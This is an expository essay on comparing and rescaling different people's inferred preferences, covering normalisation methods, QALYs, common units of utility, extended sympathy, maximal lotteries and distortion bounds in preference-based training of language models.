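MacAskill and colleagues developed their argument mainly for the case of someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. On the view they consider, she should rate each action by each theory, weight the ratings by how likely she thinks each theory is to be right, and choose the action with the highest total. Adding these ratings raises the same problem as adding Ann's rewards to Ben's, because she has to compare the sizes of different theories' ratings, and the theories themselves may provide no way to do that.

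They judge the methods by a principle of "equal say", which requires that theories a person finds equally likely have equal influence on her decisions. Range normalisation can violate it badly. Suppose Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that classes every act as either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying as absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. After range normalisation, lying is as bad by the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is by the first. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, although she is almost certain that she should lie.

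The same thing can happen with people. Suppose Finn finds 50 of 100 plans acceptable and the other 50 unacceptable, while Grace thinks one plan is wonderful, one is dreadful and the other 98 are about halfway between. If both people's rewards run from 0 to 1, Finn's standard deviation is 0.5 and Grace's is about 0.07. Variance normalisation therefore gives Grace's preferences about seven times as much weight, relative to Finn's, as range normalisation does.

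MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments, one of which is geometric. We can plot Ann's rewards for the four plans as a point in a space with one dimension for each plan. A person who is indifferent between all the plans has four equal coordinates, and these points form a straight line. A person on the line has no influence on the total, and influence grows with distance from it. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's rewards, so giving everyone the same distance means giving them the same variance.

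However, the same argument gives different results with other measures of distance. Using the largest difference along any one dimension leads to range normalisation, while adding up the differences along all dimensions leads to equalising people's average distance from their median option. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the geometry alone doesn't determine which normalisation to use, although they find the ordinary distance more natural.

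Their other argument uses voting power. Suppose we add a very small share of one person's rewards to a total that already reflects many other people's, and we know nothing about what those people want. The chance that the addition makes x overtake y is proportional to r(x) − r(y), where r is the person's rescaled reward. If we equalise the chance of changing the outcome, we should equalise the average gap between a person's options. But it also matters how much the person gains when the outcome changes, which is r(x) − r(y) again. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the sum of

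(r(x) − r(y))²

over all pairs of options, and this sum is proportional to the variance. Equalising what each person can expect to gain from a small amount of influence therefore requires variance normalisation.

This argument partly carries over to people. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory with low stakes should have less influence. This objection does not apply to Ann and Ben, who can both be treated unfairly. But the argument rests on the assumptions that each person adds a tiny share to a large total and that every option is equally likely to be ahead beforehand. These are reasonable for one voter among millions, but Ann is half of her household, and she knows that Ben would never want A.

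With people, we also need a shared set of probabilities for the options that might come up, since people may disagree about how likely each one is. MacAskill and colleagues reply that combining preferences over uncertain outcomes requires a single set of probabilities anyway. Without one, the group can't both follow everyone's unanimous preferences and satisfy the conditions for expected utility.

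### Exaggeration

Under a plain sum of fitted rewards, Ben could get his favourite plan by making all his choices more consistently. None of the rescaling methods lets him do that, because choosing more consistently multiplies his unit by the same number as his rewards. He can still misreport how his preferences are spread. According to Armstrong, any method that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes let someone gain by lying.

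Armstrong reports Cotton-Barratt's result that variance normalisation resists misreporting in some circumstances where people don't know what the others want. We can see why from the voting argument. If Ann reports r when her true rewards are u, her expected gain is proportional to the sum of (r(x) − r(y))(u(x) − u(y)) over all pairs. Among all reports with the same variance, this sum is largest when r is u multiplied by a positive number, possibly with a constant added, so she does best to report her true rewards.

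The same calculation gives a different answer for range normalisation, where every report must lie between 0 and 1. The sum is largest if Ann gives 1 to every plan above her average and 0 to the rest. Her average is 2, so she should claim to like B as much as A. If everyone does this, the procedure becomes a vote in which each person approves or disapproves of each plan.

If Ann knows Ben's preferences, she can manipulate variance normalisation too. With honest reports, C wins, which is among her worst plans. She can get her favourite, A, by pretending to like a plan that she ranks last. If she claims that B and D are both halfway between A and C, with rewards of 5, 2.5, 0 and 2.5 for A to D, the standard deviation of her rewards falls to 1.77. This widens the gap between A and C after rescaling, and A wins with 2.83 against 2.81 for C.

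### Impossible wishes and weak preferences

Suppose Ben has a twin, Bill, who has the same preferences among the household plans but also wants to walk on the Moon, which would be worth 20 to him. Including the Moon raises his range from 2 to 20, so his preferences about where to live count a tenth as much as Ben's, even though he will never get to the Moon.

We could leave out outcomes that nobody can bring about, as Armstrong does by calculating each unit only from the available policies. But then the result depends on which plans we count as available, and the household can change Bill's influence by adding or removing plans. Weighting outcomes by their probability helps under variance normalisation. If Bill has a one in a million chance of reaching the Moon, the wish adds less than 0.001 to his variance of about 0.5. But at the same odds, a wish worth 20,000 to him would still reduce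 his influence by a factor of almost 30. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar complaint about range normalisation and suggested equating the value of one dollar across theories instead, which uses a shared reference point.

Conversely, range normalisation increases the influence of people who hardly care about a decision. Suppose a third member of the household has rewards of 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.01 for the four plans. Range normalisation rescales these to 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, so C wins with a total of 2, against 1.05 for B. If she were indifferent, her range would be 0, she would have no influence, and B would win. A tiny change in what she wants can therefore take her influence from none to as much as Ann's or Ben's.

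Limited data make this worse. If somebody picks between plans at random, 100 choices for each pair will typically still leave chance gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 between the fitted rewards, and range normalisation stretches these gaps to 1. An engineer could refuse to rescale anyone whose range is below some limit, but people just above the limit would still get full influence.

### Rescaling returns instead of step rewards

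When people's rewards attach to steps, we can rescale either each step's reward or the return of a whole course of events. Rescaling each step's reward is unsafe because potential shaping can change the range of step rewards without changing behavior. The man with the dirty kitchen behaves the same whether his rewards are −2, 1 and 0 or, after shaping, 7, 0 and 0, but the range is 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. If we divided by this range, his influence on the household's decisions would depend on which version we happened to infer.

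His returns don't have this problem, because shaping shifts all returns from the same starting state by the same amount, which leaves their range and standard deviation unchanged. If there are several starting states, we should calculate the range or variance separately for each and then average.

We also need to know the returns of policies that the person would never follow, and we can't work these out if we see only the best action. For the man who washes up every time, the reward for eating out could be 0.5 or −20, so the range of his returns could be 7 or 207. Range normalisation therefore requires noisy behaviour, or choices between courses of events, even though we don't need to know the temperature.

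### An estimate of intensity or an equal share of influence

One way to read the rescaled totals is as estimates of how much people really gain. Range normalisation would then imply that Ann and Ben have the same amount at stake, and variance normalisation that Ben's temperature is 2.98 times Ann's. Their choices can't test either claim, and such claims are implausible when the list of options is short. For example, two friends might be choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant, where one is dangerously allergic to peanuts and the other slightly prefers Thai food. Narrow normalisation would make their preferences equally strong.

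On the other reading, the method gives each person an equal share of influence and makes no claim about intensity. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting this. There may be no fact about how two people's preferences compare, in which case we need a common scale only to reach an equitable agreement. Or there may be such a fact, but we may not want to act on it, for example because a person with extremely strong preferences would then decide everything. They disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare, and they don't argue that statistical methods are better than other ways of making comparisons.

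On the second reading, rescaling doesn't invent facts, but a total of 2.81 for C then doesn't mean that C does Ann and Ben the most good. The allergic friend can also reasonably complain that an equal share of influence over dinner is not enough. A broad method would help her, because the danger would be large compared with the other decisions in her life, while her friend's taste for Thai food would be small compared with his. But the engineer would need data on those other decisions, which a record of restaurant choices doesn't contain.

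## Calibrating with shared reference points or direct judgements

The two friends choosing a restaurant could compare the strength of their preferences if they knew of something that matters equally to both. Suppose a sleepless night is equally bad for both. The allergic friend would accept a sleepless night to avoid the Thai restaurant, while the other would accept only a 1% chance of a sleepless night to go there. The first preference is then at least a hundred times as strong. Researchers can compare inferred rewards the same way, by assuming that certain outcomes have the same value for everyone and measuring the rest against them.

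### Why one shared outcome is not enough

If we assume one outcome is equally good for everyone, we fix the offsets in their rewards but not the scales. Suppose plan D is the household's present arrangement, and we give it a reward of 0 for both people. Ann's rewards for the four plans stay at 5, 3, 0 and 0, and Ben's become −0.8, 0.1, 1.2 and 0. We can still multiply Ben's rewards by any positive number k, so the totals are 5 − 0.8k for A, 3 + 0.1k for B, 1.2k for C and 0 for D. As before, A has the highest total if k is below 2.22, and C does if k is above 2.73.

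Economists often set the value of a person's "outside option", meaning what she gets if she turns down every offer, to zero. This fixes only the offsets, so the rewards still can't be added. If living elsewhere is worth 0 to Cara, the lodger who moves in only under plan E, her reward for E is positive exactly when she would rather move in. But E beats A only if her reward is above 2, and her choices would fit a reward of 0.1 as well as one of 100.

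A second shared outcome fixes the scales. Suppose the researcher also asks about a fortnight's holiday, which Ann's choices put 4 above D and Ben's put 1.6 above D. If the gain from D to the holiday is equally large for both, then

k = (r_Ann(holiday) − r_Ann(D)) / (r_Ben(holiday) − r_Ben(D)) = 4 / 1.6 = 2.5,

and B has the highest total. Ann and Ben don't need to be equally well off under D, because only the size of the gain enters the formula.

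The result is sensitive to small errors in the assumption. If the holiday is worth 10 per cent more to Ben than to Ann, k is 2.75 and C wins. If it is worth 15 per cent less to him, k is about 2.1 and A wins. Errors in the fitted rewards also matter. If Ben's fitted reward for the holiday were 1.4 above D instead of 1.6, k would be 2.86.

With only two shared outcomes, no choice that Ann or Ben makes can show that the assumption is wrong. A third shared outcome allows a test. Suppose the researcher also assumes that a week without heating is equally bad for both, and finds it 3 below D for Ann and 1 below D for Ben. That implies a k of 3, not 2.5. Unless the gap is due to measurement error, at least one of the assumptions is false, although the choices don't show which.

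### Death and full health

Health economists have used two shared outcomes, full health and being dead, to compare treatments for about half a century. They count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state with a value of 0.6 counts as 0.6, and being dead has a value of 0. Schneider and van Hout (2019), in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, describe the usual way to find these values, the time trade-off. A person chooses between, say, ten years with moderate pain and a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer varies the shorter time until the person is indifferent. If that happens at six years, moderate pain has a value of 6/10. Researchers then average the values across people.

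*Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces the practice of scoring death as zero to health indices of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1970, Fanshel and Bush published an influential index that scored people's ability to carry out daily activities and treated death as a complete loss of function. In 1972, Torrance and colleagues put such scores on a utility scale and suggested that some states might be worse than death and so have negative values. Negative values have no natural lower limit, so a single answer of −9 could cancel out ten answers of 0.9. Researchers often limit or rescale negative values so that none falls below −1, but Sampson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on the right limit.

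Schneider and van Hout read the scale as a rule of fairness, not as an assumption that the two reference points mean the same to everyone. Under this rule, nobody's preferences should count for more because that person enjoys full health more. But they argue that the rule fails by its own standard, because people differ in how much of their life they would give up for better health. In data from a British study, some people refused to give up any time, while others would give up a large part of their remaining years for fairly small improvements.

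Suppose Hana values her remaining years highly and Ivan is much readier to trade them away.

| State | Hana | Ivan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Severe pain | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Unable to walk | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Hana thinks pain is worse and Ivan thinks being unable to walk is worse. Their average ranks being unable to walk as worse because Ivan's values are spread more widely. Schneider and van Hout doubt that someone like Hana barely notices the difference between these states. They find it more plausible that she minds pain a great deal but minds losing years of life even more.

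They propose to rescale each person's values so that the worst state is 0 and full health is 1, average the results, and only then convert back to the scale on which being dead is 0. This is own-range rescaling applied to health. Pain now has a value of 0 for Hana and 0.5 for Ivan, and being unable to walk has a value of 0.8 for Hana and 0 for Ivan. The averages are 0.25 and 0.4, so pain becomes the worse state.

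The standard method gives everyone the same gap between full health and being dead. Schneider and van Hout also want everyone to have the same gap between full health and the worst state. One utility scale can't meet both requirements, because the second gap is a tenth of the first for Hana and eight tenths for Ivan. Schneider and van Hout avoid the contradiction by measuring quality of health and length of life separately, in different units. But a health service choosing between extending Hana's life and relieving Ivan's pain still needs an exchange rate between those units.

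Sampson and colleagues would stop asking people to compare health states with being dead. They point out that any two states fix a scale, and suggest alternatives such as unconsciousness, sleep or the worst state the questionnaire describes. They are right about one person's values, but in an average across people, replacing one shared state with another changes how much each person counts, as it did with Hana and Ivan.

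The top of the scale is also controversial. Suppose a treatment extends two people's lives by ten years, and one of them has a lifelong disability that limits her health to 0.6. Treating her produces 6 QALYs, and treating the other person produces 10. Critics object that this fails to respect disabled people's equal worth. In *Calibrating QALYs to respect equality of persons*, Franklin therefore proposes defining full quality of life as the best health each person can achieve with the available resources. The two lives would then count equally, but the top of the scale would no longer be the same state of health for everyone.

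### Units that do not depend on preferences

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, published in August 2026, Caradonna and Raines replace the pair of shared outcomes with a change that can start from any situation. Let φ_t be a rule that turns each situation x into "x plus t units". Adding 0 units must change nothing, and adding t units and then t′ more must be the same as adding t + t′ at once. We must also be able to state the rule without knowing anyone's preferences. Several people's utilities are comparable if there is one such rule for which every person s satisfies

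u_s(φ_t(x)) = u_s(x) + t

whenever the change is possible.

Their simplest example is quasilinear utility, in which a person's utility is the amount she has of one good plus a number that depends on everything else. If the good is free time in hours, two more hours add 2 to each person's utility, however much free time they already have. Suppose an extra hour always adds 0.5 to Ann's fitted rewards and 0.2 to Ben's. Dividing her rewards by 0.5 and his by 0.2 puts both in hours, so k is again 2.5. If an hour were worth less to people who already had many, hours would not work as a unit, but some other rule might work.

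To test whether given utilities share a unit, Caradonna and Raines look at each person's gradient, which lists how fast their utility rises with each good. Suppose Ann's utility rises by 1 for each extra hour of free time and by 2 for each square metre of living space, while Ben's rises by 2 and 1. A third of an hour and a third of a square metre together raise both utilities by 1, so this bundle can serve as a unit. If Ben's gradient were (2, 4) instead, any change that raised Ann's utility by 1 would raise his by 2, so their utilities would have no common unit. If it were (−1, −2), whatever was good for Ann would be bad for Ben, and no rescaling would give them one.

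Given a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists if and only if there is no point where the gradients have a weighted sum of zero with weights that add up to 1. The weights may be negative. For example, gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 4) sum to zero with weights of 2 and −1, so there is no common unit.

For two people with different tastes, though, the test excludes very little. If we multiply Ben's original utility by 4, his gradient becomes (8, 4), and a change of −1/6 of an hour and +7/12 of a square metre raises both utilities by 1. The rescaled utilities therefore pass too, with a different unit, so the test doesn't determine k. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing among several possible units requires further economic or moral grounds.

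Their results on gambles show how much depends on this choice. Suppose Ann and Ben face gambles over prizes of nothing, 50 dollars and 100 dollars. Ann's utilities for the prizes are 0, 0.8 and 1, and Ben's are 0, 0.3 and 1. Each of the following changes could be the unit:

- **Shifting probability from nothing to 100 dollars.** A shift of one percentage point raises both utilities by 0.01, so they count equally. This gives relative utilitarianism, the sum of utilities that run from 0 to 1.
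- **Shifting probability from nothing to 50 dollars.** A shift of one percentage point raises Ann's utility by 0.008 and Ben's by 0.003. To make the two gains equal, we have to multiply Ben's utility by 2.67. The result is another weighted sum of the form in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, and other shifts that both people like give other weights.
- **Raising the chance of every prize except nothing by the same percentage.** This raises everyone's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, by that percentage. In this unit, people's utilities are the logarithms of their gains over the worst prize. Adding logarithms ranks gambles in the same order as multiplying the gains, a rule called the Nash product after the mathematician John Nash.

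Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are fixed shifts of probability, proportional increases like the last one, and mixtures of the two. Weymark objects that the squares of expected utilities would represent people's preferences just as well. The result partly answers him, because the squares have no common unit. It doesn't determine the weights in Harsanyi's sum, since each acceptable shift gives its own set of weights.

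Their theory specifies when a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as amounts of one thing, and they prove that d'Aspremont and Gevers's case for the sum still holds for such utilities. They don't claim that equal numbers correspond to equal feelings.

Money is the most familiar unit of this type. If an extra dollar raised everyone's utility by the same amount, however rich they were, we could ask people what they would pay for each plan and add up the answers. Greaves and Lederman (2016) call this assumption "highly implausible" in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Caradonna and Raines show that the assumption can also change a decision. In their example, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods, and three households buy both. One household has twice the income of the others and spends 80 per cent of it on the first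 good. Measured in money, the households' total loss is 1.55 under the tax on the first good and 1.31 under the tax on the second, so the second tax is better. If the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, and the first tax is better. The ranking changes because the richer household's losses count for more in money than in percentages.

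### Tasks with known stakes

A researcher can also use money, or something else she controls, to measure how noisy people's choices are. Suppose Ann and Ben repeatedly choose between two bundles of vouchers, one worth 5 dollars more than the other, after seeing them for only a few seconds, and keep the one they pick. Ann picks the better bundle 88 per cent of the time and Ben 69 per cent, so their log-odds are about 2 and 0.8. Log-odds are a reward gap divided by a temperature, so if the 5 dollars are worth the same to both, Ben's temperature is 2.5 times Ann's and k is 2.5.

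This is the same calculation as in the holiday example, with the better and the worse bundle as the two shared outcomes, but here the researcher can mix such tasks with the questions she cares about. Emil, the tired patient, would then presumably make more mistakes on both the tasks and the questions. On a task worth 1 to each patient, Dora's log-odds would be 2 and Emil's 0.5. Multiplying Emil's fitted reward by 4 would put relief at 4 for both patients and correct the clinic's bias towards Dora, the more careful one.

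The correction assumes that the stake is worth the same to everyone, although 5 dollars may matter more to a student than to a surgeon. It also assumes that people are as noisy in the calibration task as in the real choices. But as with Xing's tilted bars, Ben may be bad at the task and still know exactly where he wants to live, and Emil may concentrate when he can win money but not when he fills in a questionnaire.

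The researcher can partly test these assumptions. If she doubles the stake, the model predicts that each person's log-odds will double, so Ann should pick the better bundle 98 per cent of the time. She can also try a different stake, such as minutes of waiting. If Ben's temperature is 2.5 times Ann's with vouchers but 5 times with waiting, then either at least one stake doesn't matter equally to both people or a single temperature doesn't describe each person. If the two ratios agreed, that would be some evidence for the assumptions, but they could also agree because vouchers and waiting time both mattered more to Ann than to Ben by the same factor.

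### Imagining being someone else

We can also ask somebody to compare Ann's and Ben's situations directly, instead of looking for something that matters equally to both. Arrow used the term "extended sympathy" for judgements such as "it is better to be Ben under plan C than Ann under plan A". *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type and the Possibility of Social Choice* (1996) explains that he had left comparisons between people out of his original framework because economists thought no observable choice supported them.

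Harsanyi turned such judgements into a method in the 1950s. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that person's preferences as well as that person's circumstances. If the observer satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she ranks plans for Ann and Ben by

½U(x, Ann) + ½U(x, Ben),

where U(x, Ann) is the utility she gives to being Ann under plan x.

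Suppose the observer accepts Ann's and Ben's preferences about their own lives, and suppose their fitted rewards are also their utilities for gambles. We ask her to choose between A and C without knowing whether she will be Ann or Ben. If she is indifferent, 5 must equal 2k, so k is 2.5. We can then infer that B is the best plan without asking her about it. The common scale comes from the observer's view of the two lives.

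Philosophers call a person's preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another "extended preferences". Greaves and Lederman argue that people have them in much the same way as they have other preferences, since it makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. John can't act on that preference, but people can have preferences they can't act on, as when a sick person who can't recover prefers to be well.

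One objection to preferences about being someone else is that nobody could be someone else, so these preferences aren't about anything. Greaves and Lederman reply that we can describe the whole world, mark one person in it as "you", and let people have preferences between these marked descriptions. People then don't have to imagine the impossible case in which Ann is identical to Ben.

A more serious problem is that judges may disagree. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, would rather be an academic with an academic's values and pay than a financial adviser with an adviser's values and pay. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. If he is right, his preference shows which life is better by his standards, but not who is better off.

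Harsanyi thought that such disagreements disappear once the description of each life includes the causes of people's preferences, such as their genes and upbringing. He argued that the laws of psychology linking these causes to preferences are the same for everyone, so everybody will rank the lives in the same way.

Broome objects that what causes a preference is not thereby something the preference is about. Suppose a woman's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t, and that at each age they are represented by

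(t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 20 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, this number rises from 2.58 at the age of 40 to 2.72 at 60. Dividing the formula by t/100 doesn't change how it ranks comfort and excitement at any given age, but the number now falls from 6.45 to 4.53. So we can't tell from either formula whether she would rather be 60 than 40. Dividing by a number that depends on her age is like choosing a different scale for each person, which is the freedom we were trying to remove.

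If judges disagree, we have to combine their views, and the result can again depend on whose units we use. Suppose one judge puts k at 2 and another at 4. The average is 3, so C wins. But we could equally well average the value of one of Ann's units in terms of Ben's, which is 1/2 for the first judge and 1/4 for the second. That average is 3/8, so k is about 2.67 and B wins. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman show that combining extended preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem, and they recommend rules that violate Arrow's independence condition.

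Judges may also overrule the people they are judging. Ann and Ben both prefer B to D. Suppose every judge would rather be Ann under D than Ben under B, and would rather be Ben under D than Ann under B. If we follow both the judges and the two people's own preferences, we get a cycle. Being Ann under B is better than being Ann under D, which is better than being Ben under B, which is better than being Ben under D, which is better than being Ann under B.

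Greaves and Lederman argue that the natural solution, requiring judges to accept each person's ranking of his or her own possible lives, doesn't rescue the theory. They think the theory must either overrule people about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons between people undecided, or let preferences and what is better for people depend on each other with no firm starting point. Both they and Broome accept that we can compare people's well-being, but doubt that extended preferences make those comparisons true.

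Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, responds to the objection that we have no standard for comparing two minds. He argues that people can plausibly make some comparisons with others because they already compare different minds whenever they think about their own past or future. Someone who says she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager is comparing herself with a person who had different tastes and abilities. Someone who saves for old age expects a later self to get more out of the money. Pivato also describes how to build wider comparisons from narrow ones, by assuming that each person judges accurately only among people with minds similar to her own and linking these judgements together, provided they are consistent.

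Pivato claims only that rough comparisons are possible. We can say with confidence that someone healthy and safe is better off than someone dying of a haemorrhagic fever. Such comparisons are enough to justify emergency medical care, or a transfer from the very rich to the very poor. They may not be enough for Ann and Ben, since a judge who can say only that k lies between 2 and 3 can rule out D but can't choose between A, B and C.

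## Choosing when no common scale is agreed

The household has to choose a plan even if nobody can fix an exact scale for Ann's and Ben's rewards. Some rules need only a rough scale or none, and researchers have calculated how much worse the chosen plan can be without an exact scale.

### Verdicts that hold across a range of scales

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a compromise between comparing people's utilities exactly and not comparing them at all. As Pivato describes it, we rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, allow a set of possible weights, and accept a conclusion only if it holds for all of them. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer that without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against anyone's suffering.

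For Ann and Ben, a set of weights is a range of values for k, the multiplier on Ben's fitted rewards. Suppose we allow every value from 2.3 to 2.6. Each plan's total changes at a constant rate as k rises, so a plan that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it at every value in between.

| Plan | Total at k = 2.3 | Total at k = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5.07 | 5.34 |
| C | 4.6 | 5.2 |
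| D | 1.84 | 2.08 |

B is ahead at both ends, so it is the best plan. D, as before, can't win at any ratio.

A wider range for k settles less. If k can be anywhere from 1 to 4, we can rule out only D as the best plan. A also beats D throughout this range, because D's total of 0.8k stays below A's total of 5 until k reaches 6.25. Ann and Ben disagree about which of these two plans is better, so this result goes beyond what they agree on.

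*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) assumes that we can make only some comparisons between people's gains. Suppose we are sure that going from B to A would benefit Ann more than going from A to D would benefit Ben. Her gain is 2 and his is 0.8k, so k is below 2.5. Both A and B then beat C, although we haven't compared C with anything directly. If we are also sure that going from A to C would benefit Ben more than going from C to B would benefit Ann, k is above 1.5, but that doesn't settle anything further. Pivato keeps every utility function that fits such judgements and accepts a verdict only if the sum of gains supports it under all of them, so settling on a more exact scale later won't overturn any accepted verdict. He proves that, under certain conditions, the accepted verdicts are exactly those shared by every ranking that respects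 the judgements, treats people alike and meets some basic requirements of consistency.

With k between 1.5 and 2.5, the choice between A and B remains open, but the two are not tied. If they were, making A slightly better for Ann would put it ahead. But with a reward of 5.1 for her, A still loses to B when k is above 2.33. Pivato, following Sen and others, thinks we may have to accept an incomplete ranking because so many things matter to people's lives and people disagree so much about them.

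The household could pick the plan whose largest possible shortfall is smallest, but this brings back the arbitrary choice of scale, because the shortfall has to be measured in somebody's units. With k between 1 and 4, A can fall short of the best plan by up to 3 of Ann's units and B by up to 1.4, so B looks safer. In Ben's units, the largest shortfalls are 0.75 for A and 1.1 for B, so A looks safer.

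The choice of range also needs justifying. If we raise its upper end from 2.6 to 2.8, we can no longer say that B beats C. A researcher who is unsure of k will usually be unsure of where its range ends too, but a mistake there matters only if it moves an end past one of the thresholds at 2.22 and 2.73.

The Nash product avoids the need for a range by multiplying people's gains over a reference point instead of adding them. Caradonna and Raines derived it from a unit of proportional increases. If we rescale Ben's rewards by k, every plan's product changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With each person's worst outcome as the reference, B scores 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and the other plans score 0 because each gives someone their worst outcome. But the ranking depends on the reference point. If we instead measure gains against living apart, which is as bad as C for Ann and 5 worse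 than A for Ben, A wins with 5 × 5 = 25 against 3 × 5.9 = 17.7 for B. The Nash product therefore doesn't require us to compare Ann's units with Ben's, but we have to decide what each of them is entitled to if they don't agree.

### Maximal lotteries

We can also leave out rewards and use only how often people choose each option over each of the others. By Arrow's theorem, no rule can turn every such set of preferences into a group ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions. A group that only has to choose an option, rather than rank them all, can settle some of the difficult cases by drawing lots.

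The maximal lottery, which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, chooses among options without a common scale. The margin of x over y is the share of choices between them that go to x, minus the share that go to y. A lottery over the options is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this rule for training language models, partly because it needs only pairwise choices. If one option beats every other in majority contests, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise it spreads the probability over several options.

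Suppose 60 per cent of a group prefer Y to X, 65 per cent prefer Z to Y, and 70 per cent prefer X to Z. The majorities form a cycle, with margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The maximal lottery chooses X with probability 3/9, Y with 4/9 and Z with 2/9. Against X, it gains 4/9 × 0.2 from drawing Y and loses 2/9 × 0.4 from drawing Z, so its expected margin is zero. Its expected margins against Y and Z are also zero.

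In the pooled choices of equal numbers of Anns and Bens, A beats every other plan in most comparisons, so the maximal lottery picks A with certainty. The Borda count also puts A first, but adding a copy of D moves B ahead. The maximal lottery still picks A, because A still beats every other plan. This matters for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that the number of near-copies in the training data often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people prefer. They also note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting a reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win.

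The maximal lottery depends only on choices, so rescaling Ben's rewards can't affect it. But people who choose consistently still have more influence than people who waver. A beats B in the pooled data only because Ann picks A 88 per cent of the time while Ben picks B 71 per cent of the time. If both always chose their favourite, A, B and C would all tie, and the rule would exclude only D. Excluding D is also all we can conclude if we know nothing about k.

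*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turned this kind of rule into a training method. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without giving each answer its own score. They then look for a version of the language model that no other version would beat on average, with a penalty for moving far from the starting version. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a version and the one whose answers people prefer wins. The equilibrium is unique, and the basic algorithm provably reaches it when developers can set the probability of each answer separately. The paper also adapts the algorithm to large networks and tries it on a summarising task.

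*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a lottery designed to do well against its strongest opponent is pessimistic, and that pessimism isn't always the right aim in training. Pessimism is useful, though, when we want a guarantee about how badly a rule can do.

### Distortion

A rule that counts choices can choose against a minority with a lot at stake, like the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Distortion measures how much average utility such a rule can lose. It is the highest average utility any lottery could achieve, divided by the average utility of the lottery the rule picks, for the population on which the rule does worst. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had.

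Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for language models. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. The developer has choices from an unlimited number of users, but perhaps only one from each. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

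(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If a user picks her worst answer over her best 1 per cent of the time, β is 4.6 and the unavoidable distortion is about 2.34.

The proof constructs a population whose choices give no information about which answer has the highest average utility. Take β = 4.6, and suppose that 19 per cent of users have utility 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. The remaining 81 per cent have utility 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99 per cent of the time and the majority 39 per cent, so it wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The data would look the same whichever answer was special, so a rule choosing among many answers can do no better than picking at random. But the special answer has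 an average utility of 0.19, about 2.3 times the average of roughly 0.08 for each of the others.

This happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A small utility gap moves the choice probability away from 1/2 by β/4 per unit of utility, while a gap of 1 moves it by slightly less than 1/2 in total. Weak preferences therefore count up to β/2 times as much, per unit of utility, as strong ones. As choices get noisier and β approaches 0, the relevant part of the curve straightens and the distortion falls to 1. As choices become perfectly consistent, the bound grows without limit.

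Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible, and so does the maximal lottery, which is the same rule without the need to stay near a starting model. Gölz and colleagues' proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance that a person picks the answer worth u over the one worth v is at most

1/2 + (β/4)u − (σ(β) − 1/2)v,

where σ(β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). Since no lottery beats the maximal lottery, it wins at least half of its comparisons with the lottery that has the highest average utility. Averaging the formula over users then gives

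(β/4) × (average utility of the maximal lottery) ≥ (σ(β) − 1/2) × (highest average utility),

and rearranging this gives the bound above.

Standard preference training, which fits one reward model to everyone's choices, does worse. If the developer can move any distance from the starting model, the method's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound. That square is 5.5 when β is 4.6. If the trained model must stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c. Most users like c best and get a little from a, while a tiny minority cares only about b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and b does slightly better against c than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model almost never produces c, the developer is in effect choosing between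 a and b, and she picks b although a has a far higher average utility.

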